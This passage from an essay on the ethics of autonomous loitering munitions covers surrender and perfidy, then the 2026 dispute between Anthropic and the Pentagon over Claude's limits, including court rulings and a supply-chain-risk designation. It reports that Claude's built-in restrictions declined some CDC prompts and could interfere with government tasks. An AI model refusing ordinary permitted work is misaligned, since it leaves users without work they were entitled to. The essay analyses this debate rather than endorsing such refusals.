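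Kant's claim is too strong if taken literally. States have made lasting peace after terrible treachery, sometimes because one side had lost so completely that its trust was no longer needed. It is more plausible that each betrayal makes the next ceasefire harder to arrange, because each side has to offer more guarantees before the other will stop shooting. Kant's examples are also deliberate acts, whereas a missed surrender may be an accident. A single accident need not destroy confidence if the army admits it and corrects the software. But if an army keeps using a munition it knows cannot recognise surrender, its enemies will learn that giving up is useless.

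One objection to the idea that an army owes its enemies trustworthiness is that they will abuse it. A fighter could raise his hands whenever the munition appears, wait until its battery runs down, and pick up his rifle again. This would not violate the ban on perfidy as Article 37 words it, because he would be pretending to surrender in order to escape, not to kill, injure or capture anyone. The problem is real, but the munition has no crew for him to shoot while it waits, and an army can send soldiers to collect him or hold fire until he commits a hostile act. The problem is most serious when soldiers nearby depend on the munition to stop him, although soldiers have always faced this risk with surrendering men.

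A second objection, based on McMahan's view that a soldier in an unjust war has no right to kill, is that an invader who could go home at any time may be owed nothing. This doesn't apply to an invader who has surrendered, because he no longer poses the threat that made him liable to attack. The defenders also want invaders to surrender, and invaders are less likely to do so if the weapon kills those who surrender.

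The claim therefore holds in a narrow form. The enemy can demand that the army give him the few protections the law provides, and that it not advertise a protection the munition cannot deliver. He cannot demand to know where the munition is or to have a fair chance against it. The obligation is the army's, but the munition can enable the army to meet it or prevent it from doing so. Where surrender is not a practical possibility, as with an unmanned radar, the munition does not need to be able to respond to one. Against people on foot it does, and an army that cannot give it that ability should make it break off the attack when the link fails.

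### Suppliers and states: Anthropic and the Pentagon

The munition's software may come from a company with its own view of what the software is fit for. In 2026 such a view led to a public break between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude. Most of the facts are in court papers, chiefly the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

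American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the defence department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but they allowed much else, including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept those two exclusions.

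On 24 February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Hegseth praised Claude's abilities and called the company's concerns understandable, then set a deadline of 27 February. If Anthropic missed it, he said, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, a designation that excludes a company from sensitive defence systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation, which he formally signed on 3 March.

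Anthropic gave different reasons for its two limits. It told the department that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. That objection is about performance, so better models could remove it. Its objection to mass surveillance was mostly about law and values. The company argued that a promise to stay within the law was not enough, because AI makes it possible to watch Americans in ways that existing law was not written to address. It also said that dropping the limits would contradict its founding purpose.

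The department's main reason was control. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions" of the armed forces. According to Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, Anthropic's leaders said in December that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to a limit. He also said that an Anthropic executive had once questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei later confirmed to the department that the company did not object to that use. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that supported the government in court, argues on democratic grounds that officials who answer to voters should set the terms of war, and that a company embedded in military systems should not keep a private veto over lawful operations.

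The munition over the valley shows why both sides refused to give way. Anthropic's limit on autonomous warfare would probably not apply while a crew member approves each dive, but it probably would when the link fails and the munition attacks by itself. A commander would then have no time to ask the company for permission before the battery ran out. Yet without the link, an error by the model would kill someone before anybody could stop it.

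Two courts have reached opposite results. On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. It found that the company could not reach, change or switch off a model once the department had installed it, and that the department and its contractors tested each new model before use. By then the government had shifted to arguing that Anthropic might deliver a sabotaged update, but the court noted that many software suppliers could do the same. The only ground unique to Anthropic was that the department did not "trust" it because of its questions and public criticism, and the court held that punishing a company for those violated the First Amendment. The judge also pointed to an email of 4 March, a day after the formal designation, in which Michael told Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement. The court accepted throughout that the department may choose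 another supplier.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled two to one for the government in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority reasoned that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that the quarrel over the overseas operation left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. At the hearing in May, one judge had called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The majority saw no retaliation, because the department had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for years and acted only when the company refused a contract term. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the statute did not authorise the action, according to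 Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

The courts disagreed partly because they were applying two laws with different wording. The law before the California court concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, while the one before the appeals court refers to "any person", which covers an American supplier more easily. The courts also weighed Claude's refusals differently. The government stressed an incident in which Claude's commercial version declined some prompts from the CDC, the public health agency. The California court observed that Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix this and that nobody there had suspected malice. The appeals court's majority focused on the fact that restrictions inside the model could interfere with a government task at all.

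Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it probably would (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

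In September the department planned to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Shyam Sankar, the technology chief of the defence contractor Palantir, has since said that the department has replaced Claude without affecting operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

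In his announcement, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "betrayal", which by Baier's test is the language of trust. He accused the company rather than the model, as Ryan would recommend. For the department, a trustworthy supplier provides a product that does any lawful thing a commander asks, and has no say in its use. For Anthropic, trustworthiness depended on the task. It held that a supplier should not sell a model for work the model cannot do reliably, and should say so beforehand.

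These demands are less opposed than they seem from the quarrel. A commander needs to know both that the software will not refuse in the middle of a mission and what it is bad at. If a supplier states its limits in a contract, the department can plan around them or buy elsewhere. But a contractual ban is a poor substitute for evidence about performance. If Claude was too unreliable to attack without human approval, every buyer would have learned more from published error rates than from a clause, and the rates would have applied to competing models too. The objection to surveillance cannot be tested this way, and AFPI has a point there, because it is up to Congress to close a gap in the law. Until Congress does, however, "all lawful uses" includes whatever the gap permits.

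Anthropic also had to trust the department to respect its two limits on the use of the models it supplied to the military. It had no technical means of enforcing the limits, and because it could not see the department's prompts, it could learn of a breach only if somebody told it.

The farmer in the valley had no part in any of this. The limit on surveillance protected Americans, but the contract allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, which could include his phone records. The limit on autonomous warfare might have protected him while the radio link was down. With the link working, his safety would have depended on a crew member judging a picture in a few seconds, no matter which company had supplied the model.
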